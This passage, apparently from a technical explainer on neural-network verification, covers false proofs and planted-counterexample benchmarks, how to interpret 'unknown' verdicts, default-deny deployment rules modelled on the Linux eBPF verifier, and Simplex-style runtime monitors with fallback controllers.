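If the chance d that a wrong verdict is detected is 1/2, answering has a better expected score than returning "unknown" when confidence is above 87.5 percent. If d is below 1/16, answering always has the better expected score, even when the property is certainly false. On the transformer benchmark, d was probably low because the filter had left few easy-to-find counterexamples. Five detected errors would have put ACT behind α,β-CROWN there.

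If approving a bad network does r times as much harm as approving a good one does good, approval is justified only when the probability p that the network is good exceeds r/(r + 1). The competition uses r = 15, but r can be much higher in a deployment. With r = 10,000, the threshold is about 99.99 percent, and 3,000 verdicts without a known error are too few to show that a tool meets it.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

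To detect false proofs without relying on other tools, Zhou and colleagues built networks with counterexamples that they had planted themselves:

1. For half of the chosen inputs, pick a random point within distance ε of the input and a wrong class for that point.
2. Train the network to give the wrong class at that point, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier for an attack to find.
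3. At the same time, train the network to classify correctly at other points near each input, using the points that recent attacks found most difficult.
4. Run a stronger attack, and discard any query where it finds the planted point or where the training failed to produce a counterexample.

Half of the inputs have a planted counterexample, and a verifier that returns "proved" on a query with one must have a bug. The other half have none, so a developer can't assume that every property is false. The original collection has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

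VNN-COMP 2026 included a version with two networks and 60 queries. α,β-CROWN settled 59 correctly and got one wrong, its only incorrect result in the regular track. The penalty reduced its score to 440, below Vibecheck, which settled 53 without an error and scored 530. NeuralSAT settled 27 correctly, got eight wrong and scored −930. CORA returned 14 correct proofs and found no counterexamples. Vibecheck also returned 14 proofs, so the two tools' results on this benchmark were equally useful to someone who relies only on "proved" verdicts.

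Another benchmark has known answers because its networks encode logic formulas, much like the networks in the hardness proofs. SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results on the benchmark's 100 queries, and CORA had one.

### Wrong verdicts often come early

Software verifiers check a network's C code, including its rounding, so they avoid the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic. But reasoning about individual bits can be harder in the worst case than reasoning about real numbers, and these tools rarely finish on whole networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark from late 2025 with 912 programs ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. Most of the correct verdicts are known in advance. For some functions with a single 32-bit input, for example, the researchers tried every possible input.

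On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 percent, so more than a fifth of the definite verdicts were wrong. Most of these errors were false alarms. The tools wrongly reported a violation 215 times, and 121 of those reports came from CBMC. PeSCo produced all 10 false proofs. CBMC often treats a mathematical function such as the cosine as returning any value in a plausible range, so it can report a violation that the real function never causes. Running the program on the reported input exposes such an error.

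Almost all the wrong verdicts arrived within the first few seconds, whereas the correct ones were spread fairly evenly over the 900-second limit. More than half of the inconclusive results came near the limit, but almost a third came in the first seconds, often because the tool didn't support a function in the query. A quick verdict from one of these tools therefore deserves an extra check. The pattern may not apply to verifiers built for neural networks, which settle many easy queries correctly within seconds.

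The version of a tool also matters. The researchers, who help develop ESBMC, ran its older versions on the same programs. The 2022 version returned "proved" 584 times, and 234 of those proofs were false. The cause was a faulty implementation of one proof technique, which an earlier edition of the benchmark first exposed. The 2024 version made no errors, the 2025 version produced ten false proofs, and the 2026 version again made no errors but gave only half as many correct verdicts as the 2025 version. A team that updates its verifier can't assume the new version is as reliable as the old one.

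### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier returns a certificate with each "proved" verdict, and a separate, much simpler program checks it. For a ReLU network, the certificate can list the cases the verifier split the query into, with a short contradiction for each.

For example, the earlier function g is 0 everywhere between −1 and 1. A certificate that g never exceeds 0.25 would split this region at zero and show that g = 0 on each half. The checker confirms that the two halves cover the region and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't have to find the split or compute any relaxation, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own.

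Such a check would catch a false proof whatever bug caused it, as long as the checker is correct. The certificate still describes the network over the real numbers unless it allows for rounding on the deployed hardware. For some queries, the certificate may also have to be extremely long, for the complexity reasons given earlier.

Proof checking covers only some verifiers for now. Zhou and colleagues note that each proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier, so it can't check the verdicts of most other tools. VNN-COMP did not require certificates in 2026, so its results don't show how much time checking adds or what share of "proved" verdicts would pass. The annual competition for software verifiers does ask for evidence with each verdict, but it checks that evidence with other software verifiers, which can also be wrong.

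Independent checking becomes more valuable as AI systems write more of the verifiers. Vibecheck, the largely AI-written tool that came second in 2026, had no incorrect results in either track, a better record than several tools that had been developed for years. But the competition can't detect every false proof, whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier. A certificate checker could be short enough for a person to read in full, even if nobody has read all of the verifier.

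## What an unanswered query still tells us

An "unknown" neither proves nor disproves the property, but the log usually shows why the verifier stopped, and so what to try next. An interrupted run also leaves bounds on the network's outputs and often a proof for part of the input region. Across a test set, counting the unknowns separately gives firm lower and upper limits on how often the property holds, while dropping them can give a badly wrong figure.

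### Why the verifier stopped

| Cause | Typical sign | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported operation | An error in the first seconds | Another tool, or an equivalent network without the operation |
| Too little memory | An out-of-memory error | More memory, though the run may then time out |
| Loose bound, no splitting | A normal finish before the time limit | Splitting, or a tighter relaxation |
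| Timeout | The run reached its limit | More time, or another solver |
| Margin close to zero | The best bound and the best attack both end very near the limit in the property | A slightly different property |

Giving a verifier more time is often the wrong response to an "unknown". *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) sorts the failures of eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers. One of them, VeriNet, had an hour for each of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and it left 1,659 unanswered. Only 59 of these timed out, while 200 ran out of memory and 1,400 ended in errors, many of them because the software did not support the network's structure. BaDNB, which uses a graphics card, settled 2,332 of the same 2,500 queries, so most of the queries VeriNet left unanswered were not especially hard.

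More memory can turn out-of-memory failures into timeouts. On networks for handwritten digits, the verifier nnenum ran out of memory on 746 queries with a limit of 3 gigabytes. When König raised the limit to 30 gigabytes, those failures disappeared, but 667 queries timed out, so nnenum resolved only 79 more.

An "unknown" caused by a loose bound calls for refining the bound. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) describes a verifier that encloses each sigmoid curve in the network piece by piece, with an error of at most a constant times the width of the widest piece. In a test on 100 images of digits, the share of conclusive verdicts rose towards 100 percent at every radius from 0.02 to 0.18 as the number of pieces increased from 2 to 64.

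A margin near zero is a problem under the same formula because the error must be smaller than the margin. If the margin is halved, the pieces must be half as wide, and if it is exactly zero, no width is small enough.

VNN-COMP 2026 had at least one query of this kind. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and Vibecheck found 17 violated, and neither tool lost points. That makes 51 verdicts on 50 queries, so at least one query received both. This is possible only because of the tolerance for borderline counterexamples that Ladner and colleagues describe, so if the property holds, it does so by 0.0001 or less.

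More computation wouldn't make such a verdict much more useful. An engineer who needs a safety margin can treat the property as violated, and one who can accept a slightly looser limit can try to prove that the network meets that limit instead.

### Bounds left by an interrupted run

For an image classifier, the margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Let m be the smallest margin anywhere in the region. A verifier's relaxation gives a lower bound L on m, and the smallest margin among the inputs the verifier has tested gives an upper bound U.

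L is above zero after a proof, and U is zero or below after a counterexample. At a timeout, L is still at or below zero and U is still above it, so m lies somewhere between the two bounds.

For the earlier function g and the property g ≤ 0.25, the triangle bound of 0.5 gives L = 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and every test input gives U = 0.25. The verifier returns "unknown", but it has still proved that g never exceeds 0.5. If g were the error, in metres, of a distance estimate, and the rest of the system could tolerate an error of half a metre, that proof would be enough.

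An engineer can also weaken the query by shrinking the region. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search for the largest radius at which a network is locally robust around a given input. The search keeps lower and upper limits on this radius and narrows the gap by running queries at radii between them. If time runs out, it returns the current limits. Where a single query at 2/255 returns "unknown", the search might return a proof at 1/255 and a counterexample at 3/255.

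U is harder to interpret than L, because the attack may have missed a worse input. The interpretation also depends on which cases the verifier has checked. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a verifier that checks the most suspicious cases first, so a violation should turn up early. According to the paper, a purely greedy search can get stuck in one part of the tree and miss counterexamples elsewhere, so the paper also offers a variant that sometimes checks less suspicious cases.

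### The share of the region already proved

When a verifier splits the region itself, the pieces it has proved remain proved after a timeout. If each split halves the range of one input, a piece made by k halvings fills 1/2^k of the region. Suppose the verifier stops with these four pieces:

| Piece | Halvings | Share of the region | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | proved |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | proved |
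| C | 3 | 1/8 | proved |
| D | 3 | 1/8 | open |

The proved share is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 87.5 percent, although only 75 percent of the pieces have proofs. Any counterexample must lie in D. If A were open instead of D, three of the four pieces would still have proofs, but the proved share would be only 50 percent. A log that records the number of finished pieces but not their sizes therefore doesn't give the proved share.

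The calculation is harder when the verifier splits on neurons. Each piece is then the set of inputs that make certain neurons active and others inactive. Its sides are slanted, so its volume has no simple formula, but sampling can estimate the share.

The proved share is most informative for networks with few inputs. Suppose a verifier proves a property for a box 99 percent as wide as the original in every dimension. The smaller box fills 95 percent of the original volume for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but only 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10^−14, for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. Yet the image proof covers every change of up to 99 percent of the permitted size in each pixel value, which is nearly as good as a proof for the full box. For images, the largest proved radius is therefore a better summary than the proved volume.

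The proved share also measures volume, not probability. If D contains the most common aircraft encounters, a proved share of 87.5 percent may cover only a small part of actual flights.

### Stopping runs that will not finish

Timeouts use a large part of the computing time in any big verification job, because every one of them runs to the limit. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a program to recognise such runs early. It works as follows:

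1. The verifier pauses every 10 seconds and records its progress, including the current bounds, the fraction of cases proved, the depth of the splits and the margin that the initial attack reached.
2. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 200 decision trees, estimates the probability that the run will reach its limit of 600 seconds.
3. If the estimate is above 99 percent, the run stops and its result is "unknown". Otherwise it continues to the next pause.

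The experiments covered three verifiers and eleven sets of queries. On average, the method cut running time by 64 percent. It identified 84 percent of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5 percent of the runs that would have finished. The 5 percent figure excludes queries that the verifier settled in the first 10 seconds, so the loss among all settled queries is much smaller. The table shows some results for α,β-CROWN, with time in hours on a graphics card.

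| Queries | Time, full runs | Time, early stopping | Settled, full runs | Settled, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 41.9 | 1.9 | 251 | 251 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.7 | 4.9 | 361 | 360 |
| CIFAR-10 (Oval21) | 50.5 | 7.6 | 210 | 207 |
| Small digit classifier | 1.3 | 1.0 | 979 | 969 |
| All eleven sets | 325.8 | 71.4 | 5,785 | 5,768 |

Over all eleven sets, early stopping saved 78 percent of α,β-CROWN's time and lost 17 settled queries, or 0.3 percent. Ten of the 17 came from the small digit classifier, where full runs had settled 979 of 980 queries. The program therefore had almost no timeouts to learn from, and early stopping could save little time.

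The method needs hundreds of earlier runs by the same verifier on similar queries, so it suits a team that checks thousands of images on one network better than a team with a single safety property. A prediction covers only whether that verifier will finish within its time limit. If the program stops a query, the property may still be true or false, and another solver may settle it quickly.

### Running several solvers

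The time saved could go to a second solver, since verifiers often fail on different queries. König tested this by giving two solvers half an hour each instead of one solver a full hour. On the digit networks, VeriNet alone settled 1,799 of 2,500 queries and nnenum alone settled 1,754, while the pair settled 1,817. On CIFAR-10, Neurify alone settled 915 and VeriNet alone settled 841, while the pair settled 963. The pairs settled 1 percent and 5 percent more queries than the better solver alone.

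The choice of solver made a larger difference. Among the tools that use a graphics card, α,β-CROWN settled 2,247 of the digit queries and BaDNB only 1,188. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB settled 2,332 and α,β-CROWN 1,828. These were older versions with default settings, so the ranking may have changed. But a tool that does well on one family of networks can do badly on another, so briefly trying several solvers on the network in question seems worthwhile before a long run with any of them.

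If a team runs several solvers and accepts "proved" from whichever finishes first, an error in any one of them can produce a false proof. The team can reduce this risk by using some of its time to run a second solver on properties that the first has reported as proved.

### How one tool's unknowns turned out

If unanswered queries were a random sample, the answered ones would represent them fairly. Ladner and colleagues report results that can test whether they are. SuperSimple, which never splits, left many queries open that α,β-CROWN settled. The table compares the two tools on four benchmarks. The last two columns give the share of properties that hold, first among the queries SuperSimple answered and then among all queries.

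| Benchmark | Left open by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Violated | Holds, answered only | Holds, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 257 | 257 | 0 | 19.6% | 38.7% |
| ReLUSplitter | 68 | 68 | 0 | 53.8% | 80.0% |
| ACAS Xu | 94 | 85 | 9 | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| Hidden counterexamples | 49 | 3 | 45 | 100% | 23–25% |

On the first three benchmarks, nearly all the queries that SuperSimple returned as unknown were true properties. Its attack had found most or all of the counterexamples, and the queries left open were mainly ones that needed a harder proof. For the sentence classifiers, excluding the unknowns would have cut the estimated share of true properties to about half its real value.

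The last benchmark has the opposite bias, because SuperSimple found none of the planted counterexamples. It answered 11 queries, all with correct proofs, so dropping the unknowns would have suggested that every property holds. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence when someone may have had reason to hide a violation, or when the developers trained the network against the same attack. (α,β-CROWN gave a wrong verdict on one of the 49 open queries, so the last figure is a range.)

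Nobody knows the correct verdicts for most of the queries that the best tools leave open. On the 60 queries that Kaulen drew from six certified networks, SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs. α,β-CROWN also found 11 counterexamples, along with 27 proofs. Its additional verdicts were all proofs, so the properties in many of the 22 queries still open may also be true. But these queries are the hardest of the set, and their margins may be close to zero.

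*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* relates timeouts to several measurable features of the query, including the fraction of unstable neurons. That fraction had little effect when the effective gradient dimension was small, so the features act in combination. Every network in these tests was robust by construction, so dropping a timeout would have removed a robust case from the count.

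### Limits on the true rate

For a set of N queries with p proved, v violated and u unknown, the share of properties that hold lies between

p/N and (p + u)/N.

The lower limit counts every unknown as a violation, and the upper limit counts every unknown as satisfying the property. Neither limit depends on why the verifier failed, but both assume that its definite verdicts are correct.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the term "true robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that are robust, and notes that the share a verifier certifies is a lower bound on it. The wide CIFAR-10 network in Kaulen's study has a certified accuracy of 60.28 percent at ε = 2/255, and 14.33 percent of its queries timed out. Its true robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images is therefore between 60.28 and 74.61 percent.

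Dropping the timeouts would give 60.28/85.67, or 70.4 percent. That figure would be correct only if 1,008 of the 1,433 timeouts were robust, and the study contains no evidence for that number. Testing more images would reduce the sampling error, which is already about one percentage point either way. It would not narrow the 14-point gap, because a similar share of the new queries would probably time out.

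The gap also affects comparisons between networks. The table uses Ladner and colleagues' results for the two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255.

| Network | Lower limit (certified) | Upper limit | With timeouts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 72.62% | 70.7% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 74.61% | 70.4% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the two are nearly equal if timeouts are excluded, and the wide network could be more robust if we compare upper limits. These results don't show which network resists more attacks. A team that needs a proof for each image should still choose the standard network, because it has proofs for 576 more of the test images.

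The choice of statistic matters less when timeouts are rare. One experiment in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* takes circuits (the parts of a network behind a given behaviour) found by testing on sample inputs, and asks a verifier whether each still agrees with the full network on all nearby inputs. The paper reports the robust share only for checks that finished, and gives the timeout rates separately. That is enough to work out the limits:

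| Network | Circuits checked | Timeouts | Reported robust share | Limits on the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1 | 46.5% | 46–47% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 100 | 1 | 19.2% | 19–20% |
| Traffic signs | 129 | 2 | 27.6% | 27.1–28.7% |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 100 | 5 | 9.5% | 9–14% |

The paper's main finding, that most circuits found by sampling are not robust, holds however the unfinished checks would have turned out. The TaxiNet figure is less certain, because nine of the 95 finished checks found a robust circuit, and if all five that timed out would have done so too, the true share would be about one and a half times the reported one. In further TaxiNet experiments, which varied how closely the circuit had to match the network, an average of 8.6 percent of the checks timed out, so the range of possible true shares is wider.

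## Refusing deployment without a proof

Under default deny, a network is deployed only if a verifier has proved every required property, so "unknown" blocks deployment just as "violated" does. Linux already applies this rule to small programs that users load into the kernel, and it often rejects safe ones. With neural networks, developers also usually have to give up accuracy to make a network provable.

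### What the rule has to specify

A refusal can cover more or less of a system. Suppose a verifier times out on a property of one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. A regulator could

- refuse the whole system, so that no aircraft carries any of the networks;
- refuse one function, so that the old lookup table replaces that network and the other 44 stay;
- refuse one region, so that the table takes over only for the encounters without a proof, which requires a runtime monitor to recognise them in flight.

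The rule also needs an appeals procedure, since an "unknown" often has more to do with the verifier than with the network. A developer could appeal with a proof from another solver, a longer run, or a rewritten network that computes the same function. Someone other than the developer should check the new proof, because verifiers can be wrong. More test results would not be grounds for appeal, because accepting them would turn default deny into the rule that allows statistical evidence.

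Without a fixed time limit, a developer could always object that the verifier stopped too soon. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, examined how the limit affects comparisons between networks. On CIFAR-10 they cut it from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, and the same networks still offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy. For one training method, the total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. A few minutes per query therefore seems fair for a test set of thousands of images, at least on networks trained for verification. The limit for a single safety property should be much longer. Reluplex took hours to prove the strong-right rule, and even a run of several days is reasonable if the alternative is to refuse the whole system.

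No image classifier in Kaulen's measurements comes close to having a proof for every image, so nobody could reasonably demand that. A regulator could instead set a minimum certified accuracy, which already applies default deny to each image because it counts a timeout as a failure. With a minimum of 65 percent at ε = 2/255, the standard-width CIFAR-10 network would pass and the wide one would fail, even though the wide one may be more robust.

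### The case for refusing

The main argument for default deny is that whoever creates a risk should have to show it is acceptable. The developer chooses the architecture and the training method, holds the weights, and profits from the deployment. The people a failure would hurt usually can't inspect the network. The developer is also expected to supply the evidence in aviation certification and under the EU's AI Act.

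Another argument for refusing deployment is that an unknown verdict, taken alone, sets no upper limit on how often the network will fail. A dangerous output on one input in a trillion may never matter if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who chooses the inputs can make the network fail every time. A correct proof covers every input in the region, however it was chosen.

Default deny also depends less on the verifier's ability to find counterexamples. On the traffic-sign benchmark, a regulator who used PyRAT and approved every query without a known violation would have approved 44 of the 45, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for at least 35 of those 44. Default deny would have refused all 45 with either tool.

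The argument about responsibility is weaker than it looks because it establishes who must provide evidence but not what kind. If random failures are the only concern, a developer could meet that burden with many random tests. The case for insisting on a proof rests on the argument about probability, which is strongest where someone may search for inputs that cause failures.

### A working precedent in the Linux kernel

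The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a faulty program inside it can crash or compromise the whole machine. eBPF is a Linux feature that lets users run their own programs there, for example to filter network traffic. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe how the kernel decides which programs to accept:

1. A user asks the kernel to load a program in eBPF's compact instruction format.
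2. The eBPF verifier follows every path through the program. For each value it records a range and which bits it knows to be 0 or 1.
3. Before each memory access, it checks that every address in the recorded range is safe. It also checks that the program always terminates.
4. If all the checks succeed, the kernel translates the program into machine code and runs it. Otherwise it refuses to load the program.

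The verifier can reject safe programs for the same reason that interval arithmetic fails on the function g. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and the second may use the remaining 800 − u. The second record therefore ends at byte u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest. But the verifier stores separate ranges for u and 800 − u, both from 0 to 800. It adds the highest values to get 1,600, which is beyond the end of the buffer, and rejects the program.

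The verifier's equivalent of a timeout is a limit of one million explored instructions. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) tested programs in which each extra branch doubled the number of paths. The verifier processed 20 instructions for one branch and 393,224 for 16. With 18 branches, it hit the limit and rejected the program. The paper also tested 2,229 configurations of programs from the networking project Cilium. All of them passed, with an average of about 14,000 instructions each, far below the limit. Because the limit counts instructions instead of seconds, a faster computer doesn't change the verdict. A rule for neural networks could similarly limit the number of splits.

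In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of the refusals. They collected 936 reports from programming forums, code repositories and the kernel's tests, and reproduced 235 rejections on one kernel version. In 191 cases (81 percent), the developer fixed the problem by correcting the program. In the other 44, the source code was right, and the fix was in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier itself (12).

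These percentages don't give the error rate for all eBPF programs. Developers may be more likely to ask for help when a rejection makes no sense, which would raise the share of false rejections. The kernel's tests include programs that are meant to fail, which would lower it.

Refusals are also hard to act on. Zheng and colleagues found that 47 percent of the rejections returned the same general error code, and that one common message had nine causes. They built a tool that shows where the verifier lost the proof. The language model Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 of 75 programs on the first attempt when given the original log, and 38 when given the tool's explanation. Better explanations would probably help with neural networks too, since a timeout may give the developer no information about which neurons or inputs caused it.

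Two recent projects let the kernel accept an outside proof when its verifier can't show that an operation is safe. The verifier writes a formula that is true only if the program can reach that operation and break the safety condition. An ordinary solver outside the kernel then looks for a proof that the formula can never be true. A small checker inside the kernel checks the proof, so the kernel doesn't have to trust the solver or the user. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. According to Cai and colleagues, the two projects let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

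The appeal also created a new way to get an unsafe program accepted. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker of one of these projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework. The checker left some proof steps unchecked and used some incorrect algebraic rules. An attacker could use a forged proof to get the kernel to accept any unsafe program. Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved with the Lean proof assistant that it accepts a proof only if the formula can't be true. Keel rejects the forged proofs and accepts every valid one in a collection of 1,891 that the old checker accepted. Its guarantee still depends on the eBPF verifier generating the right formula.

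The eBPF rule works partly because developers can adapt to it. Their programs are short, every program has to meet the same precisely defined conditions, and a developer can often satisfy the verifier by adding a check or moving a line. A neural network can't be fixed with small code edits like these, so developers usually retrain it with verification in mind.

### Accuracy given up for a proof

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured what a network loses through this retraining. For each data set, they trained two networks with the same architecture, the first on adversarial examples. They trained the second to imitate the first one's outputs and to have tighter interval bounds, so that a verifier could prove more. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and α,β-CROWN on both. Each pair of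 figures below lists the adversarially trained network first.

| Images | ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct despite AutoAttack | Certified accuracy of the provable network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 99.47% / 99.25% | 98.97% / 98.55% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% / 79.21% | 72.41% / 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% / 53.69% | 41.99% / 36.69% | 35.84% |
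| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% / 40.06% | 33.16% / 31.14% | 28.19% |

On digits, provability costs almost nothing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the provable network makes about 2,000 more mistakes on 10,000 unaltered images.

Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about zero for the adversarially trained networks, because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to establish this, since a verifier would fail on all ten random images about 6 percent of the time even if the network's certified accuracy were 25 percent. But the result agrees with De Palma's statement in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) that verifiers can't certify such networks in a reasonable time.

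The provable network at 8/255 also does worse under attack, classifying 36.69 percent of images correctly, compared with 41.99 percent for the other network. It is the better choice only if stronger attacks exist that would push the other network below 35.84 percent, the level that the proofs guarantee. The proofs protect against attacks that nobody has found yet, but the provable network's ordinary accuracy is 20 percentage points lower. That loss may be acceptable for a system that skilled attackers will target for years, but it is too large for one that will mostly process ordinary photographs.

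This drawback will probably persist for some time. Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at larger radii has stalled. When they carefully tuned plain interval training, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.35 percent at 8/255. The newer network that Ladner and colleagues measured reaches 35.49 percent, with an ordinary accuracy of 57 percent. These figures may be slightly high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the test images.

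Special architectures can do better. Melis and colleagues cite SortNet, which limits how fast its output can change and has a certified accuracy of 40.39 percent at the same radius. Without proofs, the best result against known attacks on CIFAR-10 is 74 percent, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Training that network took 300 million generated images, so the difference doesn't come only from dropping the requirement for proofs.

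### Weighing the expected loss

A decision-maker can compare refusal with deployment by estimating three quantities: the probability p that the network causes an accident in a year, the loss L from an accident, and the yearly benefit B over the system now in use. Deployment is worthwhile if

p × L < B.

Suppose a company wants to replace a robot's controller with a neural network that would save $2 million a year, but the verifier returned "unknown" on the main safety property. The engineers think there is a 90 percent chance that the property holds, in which case they expect no accidents. If it doesn't hold, they think there is a 50 percent chance of an accident within the year. So p, the overall probability of an accident within the year, is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent.

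The company can also refuse for now and pay $100,000 for a longer run that takes a few days. If the run is certain to settle the query, the company has a 90 percent chance of being able to deploy with a proof, so this option is worth 0.9 × $2 million − $0.1 million = $1.7 million. The table gives the expected value of each choice in millions of dollars.

| Loss from an accident | Deploy now | Refuse for good | Refuse until the run finishes |
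|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 50 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.7 |

With a loss of $5 million, the company should deploy now, because an accident costs too little to justify the run. With a loss of $20 million, deploying now passes the test p × L < B, but waiting is still better. Default deny can therefore be right even when the expected loss is below the benefit, if a proof is attainable.

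The longer run may also time out. If it does, and the engineers don't change their estimate, the company faces the same decision as before. With a loss of $20 million, the run is therefore worth its price only if it has more than a 12.5 percent chance of settling the query. The engineers can use past runs on similar networks to help estimate that chance.

Refusing permanently makes sense only when the loss is very large compared with the benefit. With a loss of $20 billion, p would have to be below 0.01 percent to justify deployment. The engineers estimate 5 percent, and they could hardly justify a number as small as 0.01 percent with an informed guess about a network they can't verify.

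### When the system in use is worse

Refusing a network leaves the existing system in place, which may be more dangerous than the network. Suppose the robot's current controller has an 8 percent chance each year of causing an accident that loses $50 million. Replacing it avoids an expected loss of $4 million, which raises the benefit of deployment from $2 million to $6 million. The network's expected loss is $2.5 million, so deploying it now is worth $3.5 million. Refusing it permanently would make accidents more likely.

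A short delay can still make financial sense. A network with a proof would be worth the full $6 million a year, and with a 90 percent chance of getting one, the company can expect $5.4 million a year once the run has finished. Over a single year, waiting is better if the run is certain to settle the query and takes less than four months. The objection is decisive against refusing deployment permanently, but not against finishing a verification that is likely to succeed.

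The comparison also depends on the 10 percent chance of a flaw in the network, which is a guess rather than a measurement. The old controller, by contrast, has an accident record. If the chance of a flaw were above 24 percent, deploying now would lose money even compared with the worse controller. All copies of the network share any flaw, so an attacker who finds one bad input can use it on every robot.

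In some cases the existing system is no less safe than the network that would replace it. Refusing to deploy the ACAS Xu networks would require more storage but would not reduce safety, because the existing lookup table contains the advice that the networks approximate.

### What developers gain under each rule

If a rule approves every network without a known violation, developers can benefit from making their networks harder to analyse. The ReLUSplitter benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe shows that they can do this without changing any output.

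Suppose a neuron's input z is always between 1 and 3, so the neuron is stable and outputs z. A developer could replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which also equals z. Both new neurons are unstable, because z − 2 runs from −1 to 1. The difference between this expression and z is the earlier function g evaluated at z − 2. It is always 0, but the triangle relaxation only shows that it is at most 0.5. Every neuron that the developer rewrites in this way can add such an error, and the verifier may have to split again to remove it.

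Violations that are easy to find by attack remain easy to find after the network is rewritten, because an attack works by running the network and the rewritten version gives the same outputs. Rewriting mainly hides violations that a verifier finds only by splitting. It also works better against weak tools, since α,β-CROWN settled every ReLUSplitter query in 2026. Default deny gives the developer the opposite incentive, because a network that is harder to analyse is less likely to be approved.

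Refusing deployment without a proof gives developers a reason to choose properties that are easy to prove. For example, a network that labels every image a frog is locally robust everywhere, and interval arithmetic can prove it immediately. Requiring a minimum certified accuracy rules out this network, because certified accuracy also requires the label to be correct, and only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images show frogs, so the network would score 10%.

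Shrinking the region is harder to detect, and there can be honest reasons for it. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks that recognise objects from a robot's camera. Its queries allow the camera to move by distances such as 0.01 millimetres or turn by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. A proof for such a region is valid, but a moving robot's camera probably shakes more than that.

A regulator can limit this by fixing the properties and regions before training starts, based on how the system will be used. A developer who shrinks a region after a timeout should have to accept a narrower permission to deploy. If the proof covers camera movements of up to a hundredth of a millimetre, the permission should cover no more than that.

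## Deploying with a monitor and a fallback

Engineers can deploy a network without a proof if a monitor switches control to a fallback before the network causes harm. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor and the fallback. It is strong when the monitor checks a simple measured quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, and much weaker when the monitor has to detect the network's mistakes from an image.

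### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems. It has

- a high-performance controller, here the unproved network;
- a safe controller, simple enough to verify, which may do no more than bring the system to a halt;
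- a monitor, which decides at each step which of the two is in control.

The two controllers can do different jobs, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. The network might plan a route through a warehouse while the safe controller only brakes.

The switching rule must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the system. The states from which it can recover form the recoverable region. The rule must check that the system will still be in this region after the network's next command, not only that it is there now.

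Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds:

1. The monitor measures the speed and the distance d to the obstacle.
2. It assumes the worst command, full acceleration until the next check. The vehicle would cover 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second.
3. Braking from that speed takes 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 metres.
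4. If d is below 1.01 + 10.40 = 11.41 metres, the monitor applies the brakes now. Otherwise it lets the network's command through.

A rule based only on the current braking distance of 10 metres would act too late. At d = 10.5, it would let the network accelerate once more, leaving 9.49 metres for a stop that needs 10.40.

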